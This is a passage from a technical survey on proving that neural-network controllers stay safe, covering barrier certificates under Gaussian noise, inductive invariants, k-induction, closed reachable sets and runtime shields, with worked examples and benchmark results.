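None of these theorems guarantees that the certificate will be a low-degree polynomial or a small network, and Liu leaves open whether an algorithm could compute a certificate for every robustly safe system. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Cao and colleagues had a language model propose certificates for 105 stability and safety problems, checked the proposals with solvers and Lean, and obtained verified certificates for 81 of the problems.

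### Random noise

Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, which puts no limit on the size of a disturbance. A large enough disturbance could then carry the system from any safe state into an unsafe one in a single step. If the probability of such a step is at least some ε > 0 from every safe state, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵀ, which tends to zero as T grows. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero, even if ε is so small that a failure is unlikely within the lifetime of the universe.

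A useful guarantee has to name a horizon. Suppose a function B meets four conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at most γ at every start.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of B after one step is at most c higher than its current value.

Then the probability of failure by step T is at most γ + cT.

To prove this, we freeze each run at its first unsafe state, since it might otherwise leave the unsafe set before step T. B rises by at most c per step on average until the run freezes and doesn't change afterwards, so the average of B at step T is at most γ + cT. B is at least 1 for every failed run and never negative, so the proportion of failed runs cannot exceed this average.

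Suppose the braking vehicle's speed follows v' = 0.5v + w, where w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The starting speed is between −0.1 and 0.1, and a speed of 1 or more in either direction is unsafe. With B = v², the starting value is at most γ = 0.01. The average next value is 0.25v² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001 is enough. The bound is 2% at T = 100 and reaches 100% at T = 9,900, where it no longer guarantees anything.

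This calculation ignores the fact that B usually falls by three quarters at each step. If the average next value is at most aB + c, with a no greater than 1 − c, a better bound on the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − γ)(1 − c)ᵀ

The proof, again by induction, shows that the chance of surviving T steps from a state x is at least (1 − B(x))(1 − c)ᵀ. This is true for T = 0 because B is at least 1 in unsafe states. After one step from x, the average of 1 − B is at least 1 − aB(x) − c, which is at least (1 − B(x))(1 − c).

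| Horizon T | γ + cT | 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − c)ᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 10.4% |
| 9,900 | 100% | 63% |
| 30,000 | no information | 95% |

The choice of B makes a far greater difference. In the same system, the function

B = (e^(2500v²) − 1)/(e^(2500) − 1)

also meets the four conditions, and the simple bound γ + cT at T = 9,900 is then below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The noise is tiny compared with the distance to the unsafe speeds, but v² grows too slowly with v to make use of that.

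Harold Kushner developed bounds of this kind in the 1960s. In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2011), Steinhardt and Tedrake credit him with a version in which the probability of success decays exponentially instead of linearly, and add an algorithm for finding suitable functions. They use exponential functions for the reason just given. They also explain that c usually has to be positive, because a function that never rises on average generally doesn't exist unless the noise fades to zero near the point where the system settles.

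Their main test was a pendulum kept upright by a controller running at 100 steps per second. For a fairly large region of starting states, they bounded the probability that it would tilt more than 30° within an hour, or 360,000 steps, at less than 1 in 1,000. If B is scaled to reach 1 at failure, this bound allows B to rise by an average of less than 3 billionths per step. A linear model gave an estimate of the true probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰, but the region with a good guarantee was nearly as large as the region where failure is actually unlikely.

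The bound was much looser for a spoked wheel rolling down uneven ground. After approximating the noise as Gaussian, Steinhardt and Tedrake showed that the wheel had less than a 50% chance of stopping within 12,647 impacts. Earlier calculations had given an average of 643,600 impacts before the wheel stopped.

In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) apply the same bound to a closed loop with Gaussian noise at each step, where neural networks represent both the plant and the controller. They divide the safe states into regions, enclose the combined network between linear functions in each region, and search for a polynomial B. A linear B would be useless, because B must be nonnegative everywhere and any linear function that isn't constant becomes negative somewhere. The method handled networks with several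 layers and hundreds of neurons per layer.

*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses a neural network for B itself, which allows more complicated shapes than a polynomial of fixed degree. Neither method unrolls the closed loop, because the four conditions concern only one step. The user accounts for the horizon afterwards by multiplying c by T, so a single B gives a bound for every horizon until γ + cT reaches 1.

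## Finding and checking an invariant for a neural network controller

Proving safety with an inductive invariant requires finding a candidate set and then using a program to check that it meets the three conditions. The start and safety conditions only compare sets of states, so they are easy to check for simple shapes. The step condition involves the network, and checking it takes most of the computation.

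### What the one-step check costs

The step condition contains only one copy of the controller, unlike an unrolled formula, but the check must cover the whole candidate set, including states that the loop never visits. In a maze problem from Zhou and Tripakis, the candidate set measures 0.7 by 0.4, which is 28 times the area of the start set, a square with sides of 0.1.

Unrolling therefore takes more computation as the horizon grows, while the invariant check takes more as the region grows in volume or dimension. Li and colleagues encounter the second kind of growth when they build control invariant sets from a grid of equal boxes, since the number of boxes is the product of the numbers of divisions along each axis.

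Overapproximation still causes errors, but they don't build up from step to step, and splitting the candidate can remove them. Suppose the state is a single number x, with x' = x + u and u = −0.5x, and the candidate contains all x from −1 to 1. The true next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but a tool that treats u as independent of x gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5, so the check fails. If the tool splits the candidate at zero, then for x between 0 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0, which puts x' between −0.5 and 1, inside the candidate. The other half is symmetric, so two pieces are enough to prove that the system stays in the set forever.

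Splitting the candidate into small enough pieces will always prove it invariant if the plant and network are continuous, the candidate is bounded, and every true next state lies inside it by some fixed margin. Without a margin, as with the braking vehicle's invariant p + 2v < 1, the splitting may never end.

### Dividing the proof between two solvers

A general solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, such as Z3, can express the whole step condition but is slow on large networks. Network verifiers handle the network much faster but often can't express the plant. Zhou and Tripakis found that existing verifiers did not support adding a network's input to its output, which even a plant as simple as x' = x + 0.1a requires. Plants with several possible next states were also an obstacle.

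They therefore divide the proof with a bridge predicate, a statement about the state x and the action a that links two smaller proofs about the candidate S:

- If x is in S and a = π(x), then the bridge is true of x and a.
- If the bridge is true of x and a, then every possible next state is in S.

Together these imply the step condition. The network verifier checks the first, and Z3 checks the second. If S is inductive, a valid bridge always exists, since "x is in S and a = π(x)" is one. That bridge is useless, though, because it puts the whole network back into the second proof. A useful bridge leaves out most of the network's detail but keeps enough of the link between state and action for the second proof to succeed.

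Zhou and Tripakis use a small counter to show why a bridge about actions alone can fail. The counter should cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The plant resets it to 0 if the network's output is zero or more, and adds 1 if the output is negative. The network outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3, so the set {0, 1, 2, 3} is inductive. The most precise statement about the actions alone is that the action is −1 or 1. The second proof then has to allow the action −1 at state 3, which leads to 4, outside the set. A bridge that also mentions the state avoids this by requiring the action to be −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3.

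Their algorithm builds such a bridge automatically. It starts with all of S as one piece, and the network verifier computes a range containing every action the controller takes there. Z3 then checks whether every state in the piece, combined with every action in the range, leads back into S. If so, the piece and its range become part of the bridge. If every combination leads outside S, the candidate isn't inductive and the algorithm stops. If only some do, the algorithm cuts the piece in half along each dimension and tries again on the smaller pieces. The first of the two proofs needs no separate check, because the verifier's ranges always contain the true actions.

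In the maze tests, the network steers an object in two dimensions. The object must stay between 0.22 and 0.98 horizontally and between 0.54 and 0.98 vertically. Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate invariant themselves, a slightly smaller rectangle, and used it for every network. The table shows some results for the two-layer networks.

| Neurons per layer | Undivided check with Z3 | Divided check | Splits | Result |
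|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 12 | inductive |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | 8 | inductive |
| 64 | over 1 hour | 0.8 s | 15 | inductive |
| 128 | over 1 hour | 2.2 s | 64 | not inductive |
| 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 s | 38 | inductive |

Each split turns one rectangle into four, so the bridge for the largest network has 115 pieces. In a second maze, the object moves between half and all of the distance the network chooses. The algorithm verified all nine networks there, and the largest took 5.2 seconds and 102 splits. The undivided check again timed out on every network with more than 56 neurons per layer.

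The number of neurons had little effect on the number of splits, which suggests that the method can handle large networks when there are few state variables. But the tests had only two state variables, so they don't show how well it works with more. The bounded problem was also not especially hard. The reachability tool NNV followed the largest network through 50 steps of the first maze in a few seconds, although NNV and JuliaReach both failed on some of the other networks because of overapproximation.

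### Fixing the shape in advance

A common way to find a candidate is to choose a template, which fixes the shape of the set and leaves some numbers unknown. For the braking vehicle with u = −0.5v, one template is

v ≥ 0 and p + cv ≤ d

where c and d are unknown. One step turns p + cv into p + (1 + 0.5c)v, so the vehicle stays in the set only if 1 + 0.5c ≤ c, which means c ≥ 2. To contain the worst start, d must be at least 0.1 + 0.4c, and to exclude the wall it must be less than 1. Any c from 2 up to just under 2.25 therefore gives an invariant. With the gentler controller, u = −0.3v, the step condition needs c ≥ 3.33, which pushes d above 1.4, so this template has no solution.

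*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses polynomials as templates and lets a solver choose the coefficients. In one example, a pendulum starts within 20° of upright and must stay within 90°. A higher degree allows more complicated shapes but makes the search larger. The search also grows with the number of variables, since a polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,820 in twelve.

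A template may contain no invariant, as with boxes for the rotating square. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) explain why boxes fail for many mechanical systems in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*. Suppose the controller applies a force u, so the position x₁ changes at the rate x₂ and the velocity x₂ at the rate u. Take the box in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. At the corner (1, 1), the position is at its limit and still increasing, so the system leaves the box whatever the controller does.

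Adding one more limit solves the problem. Under the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the set in which x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ all lie between −1 and 1 is invariant, because the motion never points outward at any edge:

- At x₁ = 1, the limit on the sum makes x₂ zero or negative, so x₁ does not increase.
- At x₂ = 1, x₁ is between −1 and 0, so x₂ changes at a rate of −1 or less.
- At x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at a rate of −2.

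The opposite edges follow by symmetry. Harapanahalli and Coogan automate this check for neural controllers by treating the extra sum as a third variable. The set then becomes a slice through a three-dimensional box, and a network verifier bounds the motion on each face. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so the number of checks grows linearly with the dimension. But each check must cover a whole face, which makes it harder to get tight bounds for large sets.

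Harapanahalli and Coogan train the controller to pass the check by adding a penalty whenever the computed motion on a face of the polytope might point outward. For a Segway model with three state variables, training and proof together took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 seconds for a rival method that samples the boundary of the set. But the rival method's invariant was about 100 times as large. They suspect this is because their polytope was fixed, while the rival method could adjust its set during training.

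### Taking the invariant from a proof about the plant

For some plants, engineers have already proved which actions are safe, and the invariant from that proof can be reused for a neural controller. Teuber and colleagues start from proofs in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine programs with differential equations. Each proof concerns a control envelope, a rule that may permit several actions in the same state. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations when the gap and relative speed meet certain conditions.

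The existing proof shows that the plant never leaves the invariant as long as the controller takes only actions that the envelope permits. The remaining step is to check that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant. This check doesn't involve the plant's motion, but together with the existing proof it guarantees safety for an unlimited time.

The conditions in an envelope often contain products and powers, so Teuber and colleagues replace these with piecewise-linear bounds from OVERT and look for possible violations. Each possible violation lies in a region where the ReLU network is affine, so a general solver can check the original condition there without encoding the whole network. This check removes false alarms and makes the method complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.

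They applied it to networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, the same task as in the competition's VerticalCAS problem. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. The analysis covered other aircraft in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible near-collision. It left out the advisory that means "no conflict".

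The program proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in 21 and 17 minutes. The other six were unsafe. For each, the program took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list all the violations, which filled 5,259 to 49,428 regions. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advised descending at that rate, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. When Teuber and colleagues also considered aircraft that were climbing or descending, a partial search found violations even for the two networks that were safe in level flight.

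In another test, a network steered a Zeppelin in changing wind. The controller performed very well on average, but the analysis showed it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because of unlikely gusts.

This approach avoids searching for an invariant, but it needs a suitable proof about the plant. It can also reject a safe network if the network sometimes outputs a harmless action that the envelope doesn't permit.

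### Training a certificate with counterexamples

If no proof or obvious template is available, a neural network can represent the certificate. Much of the recent work uses Lyapunov functions, which prove both safety and convergence. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every run until the system reaches the target. A run that starts in the set V ≤ c therefore never leaves it. If this set contains every initial state and no unsafe states, it is an inductive invariant.

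The training program usually adjusts V, and often the controller too, until the conditions hold at many sampled states. It then looks for states where they fail, adds these counterexamples to the training data and trains again. The search can follow gradients towards likely violations, which is fast, but a proof requires a verifier to rule out violations over the whole region.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows why both stages of training matter. The first stage samples states inside and outside the current estimate of the region from which the system reaches its target, and expands the training area to follow successful runs. Without it, the second stage, counterexample training, failed on a cart-pole with four state variables. With the first stage alone, every simulated run reached the target, but none of the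 trained certificates passed verification. The two stages together produced a verified certificate in all five attempts.

Their final check uses α,β-CROWN, a network verifier. A later tutorial from the same group, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), describes how the program applies branch-and-bound to the certificate's conditions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that interval bounds are often useless on large regions, and that bounds that also use the function's derivatives take slightly longer for each subregion but greatly reduce the search.

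The design of V can also guarantee a condition that the verifier would otherwise have to check. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are, by construction, positive everywhere except at the target. The method can then certify a region larger than the one used for training, without retraining the networks.

### How verified certificates scale

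The largest results depend heavily on the structure of the system and on what the certificate proves. The times from Li, Zhong and colleagues cover only verification, while the other three also include training.

| System | State variables | What the proof establishes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six two-variable problems (Li, Zhong and colleagues) | 2 | every run in the region reaches a small set around the target | 3 to 4 s each |
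| Cart-pole (Li, Zhong and colleagues) | 4 | the same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane (Li, Zhong and colleagues) | 6 | one set is invariant | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov) | 10 | runs that stay in the region approach each other | 11 minutes |
| Line of 28 vehicles (Harapanahalli and Coogan) | 56 | one polytope is invariant | 25 minutes |
| Network of oscillators (Alavi and colleagues) | 13,659 | the controller can keep the system safe | 13 minutes |

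The first three rows show how quickly verification time can grow for ordinary nonlinear systems. On the two-variable problems, α,β-CROWN was about 40 to 10,000 times as fast as the general solver dReal. The verified region for the cart-pole had a volume of about 306, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier method. For the six-variable quadrotor, Li, Zhong and colleagues verified only a thin band of states around one set. This proves that the set is invariant, but not that the quadrotor reaches its target.

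Another controller, trained for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, reached the target in more than a million simulated runs. But longer searches still found states that violated the certificate's conditions, so there was no proof.

Checks of this kind have become a standard test for network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov problem for the planar quadrotor. A ReLU network replaces the equations of motion, so the verifier doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies to the approximate plant, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

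*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) verifies a much larger region for a ten-variable quadrotor, with positions from −10 to 10 and velocities from −5 to 5 in each direction. But the paper does not prove that the region is invariant, and some simulated runs left it before returning. For each piece of the region, the check also requires 2ⁿ calculations, where n is the number of state variables. That is 1,024 for ten variables and more than a million for twenty.

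The 56-variable result benefits from a repetitive structure with limited connections between vehicles. All the vehicles share one small network, which takes only a few positions and velocities as input, and the invariant has a separate six-sided region for each vehicle. The proof allows for a 10% disturbance in each vehicle's acceleration.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) handle systems with thousands of variables by assuming that the system is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. They also assume that an unsafe state stays unsafe if any variable increases, as with traffic density above a limit. They then train a barrier certificate B that never decreases when a variable increases.

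A few corner checks can then replace a search through each box. In the simplest version, if B is above the invariant's threshold at the box's lowest corner, the whole box is outside the invariant. Otherwise, the program checks B at the next state from the highest corner. If B is below the threshold there, it is below the threshold at every next state from the box, because none of them is higher in any variable. The largest oscillator network needed only 13,666 simulator queries. Two rival methods, which did not use monotonicity, failed within 12 hours on predator–prey systems with three or more variables.

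Many feedback controllers break this assumption. The braking vehicle with u = −0.5v is monotone, because neither p' = p + v nor v' = 0.5v decreases when p or v increases. The controller that aims to stop the vehicle at p = 0.5 makes the system non-monotone, because v' = 0.4v − 0.05p + 0.025 falls as p rises. This position correction is also what made the vehicle safe under disturbances. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but such embeddings usually track upper and lower bounds on each variable, which can reintroduce the errors of interval arithmetic.

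### What a failed search means

A search for an invariant can fail even when the system is safe, because the template is too simple, the training stopped too early or the verifier's bounds are too loose. Better methods can rule out some of these explanations. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU certificate is valid, so a solver can show that a certificate is invalid rather than only fail to prove it valid.

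Zhou and Tripakis disproved only one candidate rectangle for the network with 128 neurons per layer, so a different set might still prove the maze safe.

Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with an unsafe set of the kind described above is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate. Restricting the search to monotone functions therefore excludes no safe system. Training can still fail to find a certificate, and their algorithm then reports failure, which leaves open whether the system is safe.

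Proving that a system is unsafe requires a run from an allowed starting state to an unsafe state. In the aircraft study, every state in the invariant counts as an allowed starting state, so Teuber and colleagues could follow a violation forward without first showing that the system could reach that violation.

### When the proof is about a different controller

Many of the best results come from training the controller and certificate together. The proof is then about a new network, which is also the objection to training a controller for tighter reachable sets. For the line of vehicles, Harapanahalli and Coogan trained the controller only for invariance, with no other measure of good driving. They trained their Segway controller both for invariance and to imitate an existing linear controller.

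Retraining a controller to make a proof possible may be reasonable while it is still under development. If the controller is already in use, a verifier can keep the network fixed and search only for an invariant, but this can't succeed if the network is unsafe. Teuber and colleagues describe the shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time as the main obstacle to further case studies.

Zhu and colleagues keep the original network and add a shield, a simple program that can override it. They fit the program to the network's actions, then search for an invariant that holds under the program's control. If the proof fails, they use counterexamples to find other programs. For the pendulum, the program is a single linear formula, −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity.

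While the system runs, the shield predicts the state that the network's next action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which is proven to keep the system inside the invariant. The shield never had to override the network in the pendulum simulations, and it typically added a few percent to the computation across the full set of tests.

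The guarantee covers the network and shield together, so the network may still be unsafe on its own. The shield also needs an accurate plant model while the system is running, because an error in the predicted state could let an unsafe action through.

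## Proofs that combine a few unrolled steps with induction

An inductive proof often fails because the safety condition alone admits states that no run reaches, and a stronger condition may be hard to find. Unrolling the loop for a few steps sometimes removes the need for a stronger condition. The tool then checks only those few steps, and induction extends the result to every later step.

### k-induction

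Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck introduced k-induction in 2000 to verify digital circuits. Ordinary induction assumes that one state is safe and proves that the next one is safe too. k-induction assumes that k states in a row are safe, which gives the proof more to work with. It has two parts:

- **Base:** in every run, the first k states, x₀ to xₖ₋₁, are safe.
- **Step:** after any k consecutive safe states, the next state is also safe. The k states may begin anywhere, not only in the start set I.

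The base case and the inductive step together prove safety for all time. If a run became unsafe, it would have a first unsafe state xₜ. The base case rules out t < k, so the k states just before xₜ would all be safe. The inductive step then implies that xₜ is safe, which is a contradiction.

The base case is a bounded model-checking problem. For the inductive step, a solver looks for k safe states followed by an unsafe one, using k copies of the network and without requiring the first state to be an initial state. If it finds such a sequence, the system may still be safe, because the sequence may not occur in any actual run. The usual response is to increase k and try again.

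### How much a larger k can replace

Suppose the braking vehicle applies u = −v at every step, so that it stops after one step. Ordinary induction still can't prove p < 1, because that condition doesn't limit the speed. Induction with k = 2 can, because the second of any two consecutive states has speed zero. The third state therefore has the same position as the second, which is safe by assumption. The base case holds because the first two positions are at most 0.1 and 0.5.

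With the original controller, u = −0.5v, the proof of p < 1 fails for every k. A vehicle with v = 0.4 and p = 0.2 + 0.8/2ᵏ passes through k safe states and then reaches the wall at p = 1. For k = 3, its positions are 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. No real run contains these sequences, because p + 2v is above 1 in all of them and never above 0.9 in a real run. Raising k only makes the sequences longer, but adding the condition p + 2v < 1 excludes them all.

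A third controller lowers the speed by 0.2 per step until the vehicle stops, so u = −min(v, 0.2). Induction on p < 1 alone fails for every k, because a fast enough vehicle can take any number of steps to stop. If we add the condition that v is between 0 and 0.4, every vehicle stops within two steps, and k = 3 is enough.

| Controller | Condition to prove | Smallest k that works |
|---|---|---|
| u = −v | p < 1 | 2 |
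| u = −min(v, 0.2) | p < 1 | none |
| u = −min(v, 0.2) | p < 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.4 | 3 |
| u = −0.5v | p < 1 | none |
| u = −0.5v | p < 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.4 | none |
| u = −0.5v | p + 2v < 1 and v ≥ 0 | 1 |

For a system without disturbances, let Sₖ be the set of safe states from which the next k−1 states are also safe. The inductive step of k-induction holds exactly when the closed loop can't leave Sₖ. Every successful k-induction proof therefore contains an ordinary inductive invariant, Sₖ, but writing it down takes k−1 copies of the closed loop. For u = −v, this invariant is the set with p < 1 and p + v < 1. For u = −0.5v, each increase in k only adds one more condition from the search for the largest invariant, which never terminates.

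For finite systems, Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck made the method complete by requiring all the states in the sequence to be different. For some k, the method then either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The requirement doesn't help with the braking vehicle, because the vehicle never returns to an earlier state while it is moving.

A larger k also makes the queries harder to solve, as in plain unrolling. The step query can even be harder than a bounded check of the same length, because its first state can be anywhere in the safe region, which leaves more ReLUs undetermined. A bounded check begins in the start set, which is often small enough to fix many ReLUs as active or inactive.

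### k-induction for Internet traffic control

Amir and colleagues added k-induction to their tool in whiRL 2.0. The tool alternates between a bounded search for violations and a k-induction query, and raises k when neither gives an answer. Their main test was Aurora, a network that sets a computer's sending rate. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and takes 30 inputs, three for each of the last ten rate changes.

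k-induction can also prove liveness properties. The solver searches for k consecutive states in which the desired event doesn't happen. If no such sequence exists, the event happens at least once in every k consecutive states of any run. This is stronger than the original property, which sets no deadline. Aurora, a learned congestion controller, should recover from any situation, so every state is treated as an initial state and the proof needs no separate base case.

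The first property is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent. whiRL 2.0 proved it at k = 2 within a few seconds, using a query with 96 ReLUs. The second property is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor. The proof needed k = 5, a query with 240 ReLUs, and about 4.5 hours.

The larger k probably accounts for only part of the difference in time. The second property also leaves a much larger region to search, because it allows a key input, the ratio of sending rate to arrival rate, to be any number from 2 up, while the first property fixes it at 1.

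Consecutive states share nine of their ten observations, so the tool also forces the copies of the network to agree on those nine, which rules out many impossible sequences. The newest observation can take any value that counts as excellent or poor, so the proofs don't depend on a detailed model of the Internet.

The third result concerns Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of streamed video. whiRL 2.0 proved with k = 1, in about 20 minutes, that Pensieve lowers the resolution when downloads are slow, assuming each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. An earlier version of the tool had neither proved nor refuted this property.

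whiRL 2.0 can also search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user fixes a range of inputs, such as excellent conditions, and the tool looks for the largest cut in the sending rate that the network might choose. It does this by binary search: it tests a threshold, asks a network verifier whether any input in the range leads to a larger cut, and halves the remaining interval. The search takes a few seconds. The safety property that Aurora never lowers its rate in excellent conditions is false, but this gives a proven limit on how much it can lower it. A similar search over the inputs finds how bad conditions must be before Aurora always lowers its rate.

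These limits are much weaker than inductive invariants. Each one describes a single pass through the network, and the search never checks whether the next state stays within the same range. Such a limit can serve as a lemma in a longer proof, but by itself it does not prove anything about how the closed loop behaves over time.

Amir and colleagues also used the limits to compare several Aurora networks, which they had trained on the same data until the networks earned similar rewards. In some, whether the network wrongly kept its rate up depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, while in others it depended on their absolute size. Networks with similar training rewards can therefore behave quite differently in new conditions.

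Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, use the same kind of search during training. For example, if a network's output should be above 0, the search might prove only that it is above −5, and later that it is above −2. The training program adjusts the rewards based on the remaining gap.

### k-inductive barrier certificates

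Anand, Murali, Trivedi and Zamani combined k-induction with barrier certificates in 2022. Their basic certificate is a function B that must be at most 0 in the first k states of every run and above 0 in every unsafe state. Whenever B is at most 0 in k consecutive states, it must also be at most 0 in the next one. B can therefore have a simpler shape than an ordinary certificate.

The rotating square shows the benefit. No upright box is invariant under a 45° rotation, but an upright square is 2-inductive. Two rotations make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself, so the third state is inside whenever the first one is. Take the square in which x and y lie between −1.45 and 1.45. It contains the first two states of every run, whose coordinates never exceed √2, and it excludes the unsafe states x ≥ 1.5. The function

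B = max(|x|, |y|) − 1.45

is therefore a k-inductive certificate with k = 2. The ordinary invariant behind it is a regular octagon, the part of the square that stays inside it for one more step.

If each step turned the state by only 1°, the same square would need k = 90. A search over boxes would then need 90 copies of the loop to succeed, whereas a disc proves safety with one.

*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) replaces the single function with a set of functions, which allows more kinds of templates. It also combines k-induction with interpolation, another method from hardware verification, because each can succeed where the other fails. *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) instead uses a function that assigns a number to each pair of states and marks every pair in which the second state is reachable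 from the first. The system is safe if the function marks no pair made up of a start state and an unsafe state. In one of the paper's examples, a linear function proves safety although no polynomial barrier certificate of degree 2 exists, but the function has twice as many variables as a barrier certificate.

A recent neural method by Alavi and colleagues also covers k-inductive certificates. They prove that a system is safe exactly when it has such a certificate. If B can be any function, every safe system already has a certificate with k = 1, so a larger k doesn't make more systems provable in principle and only makes a simple B more likely to work.

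### Reachable sets that close on themselves

Step-by-step reachability can also produce an unbounded proof when a computed set falls inside the union of the earlier ones. The calculation then produces the invariant, so the user doesn't have to propose a candidate.

A system that settles down doesn't always give such a proof. Suppose x' = 0.5x and x starts between 0.8 and 1. The exact sets after each step are 0.4 to 0.5, then 0.2 to 0.25, then 0.1 to 0.125, and so on. Each set contains new states, so the calculation never ends. Now suppose the tool rounds both ends of every range outward to a multiple of 0.1.

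| Step | Exact range | Range with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.125 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 0.0625 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.025 to 0.03125 | 0 to 0.1 |

The range at step 5 is the same as the range at step 4, so x stays within the computed ranges forever. The overapproximation makes this unbounded proof possible here. The computed sets must be loose enough that a later set falls inside the earlier ones, but tight enough to exclude the unsafe states.

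In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) apply this approach to ReLU controllers that choose among a few actions. They enclose each set of states in polytopes whose faces point in directions the user chooses in advance. For each action and direction, a mixed-integer program finds how far the next states can extend. The method encodes the network exactly, so the errors come from the polytopes and approximating nonlinear plants.

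The choice of directions often determines whether the proof succeeds. In the cruise-control problem of Bacci and colleagues, the car ahead drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the controlled car must not hit it. Boxes don't record how the two cars' positions are related, so they produce a false alarm. Octagons track the distance between the cars, but they also track the cars' positions along the road, which grow forever, so no set falls inside an earlier one. Bacci and colleagues therefore chose directions that measure the distance between the cars and ignore their position on the road, which gave a set that was safe and closed.

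For each problem, they trained several controllers with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 ReLUs, and allowed up to 300 seconds for each proof. The averages in the table cover only the successful proofs.

| Problem | Directions | Controllers proved safe | Average step at which the sets closed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
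| Cruise control | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with measurement noise | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a few of the cruise controllers remain safe under noise. But their method can't prove a controller unsafe, so it may have failed to verify the other 17 only because the sets were too loose or time ran out.

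The cart-pole proofs also cover less than the usual task. They show that the pole never tilts more than 12°, but Bacci and colleagues removed the usual limits on the cart's position, and the chosen directions do not include it. A controller that keeps the pole balanced would therefore count as safe even if the cart rolled away forever.

The method is not guaranteed to terminate. It works best when the loop pulls states together in every direction that the polytopes record, and when the user can leave out any variable that grows without limit.

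### Returning to a known safe region

A proof can also use a region that the system can leave, as long as the system always returns. Suppose a set S contains every initial state, and every run that begins in S returns to S within m steps without becoming unsafe on the way. Any run from an initial state is then a series of safe stretches of at most m steps, so it is safe forever. Checking this takes an unrolled formula with up to m copies of the controller.

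*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proves in this way that a controller never loses a simplified game of Pong. A ball bounces off the walls and ceiling, and a paddle must stop it from hitting the floor. S contains the states in which the ball is in the upper half of the screen. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so it should be back in the upper half within 40 steps. Bounces don't change its vertical speed, so the same argument applies each time it returns.

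Bastani and colleagues used their program VIPER to train a decision tree with 31 nodes to imitate a neural network that plays a paddle-and-ball game. The tree scored perfectly in 50 test games of up to 250 steps, but the solver Z3 found a failure: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Either adding one node to the tree or making the paddle one unit longer was enough for a complete proof, and each check took under 5 seconds.

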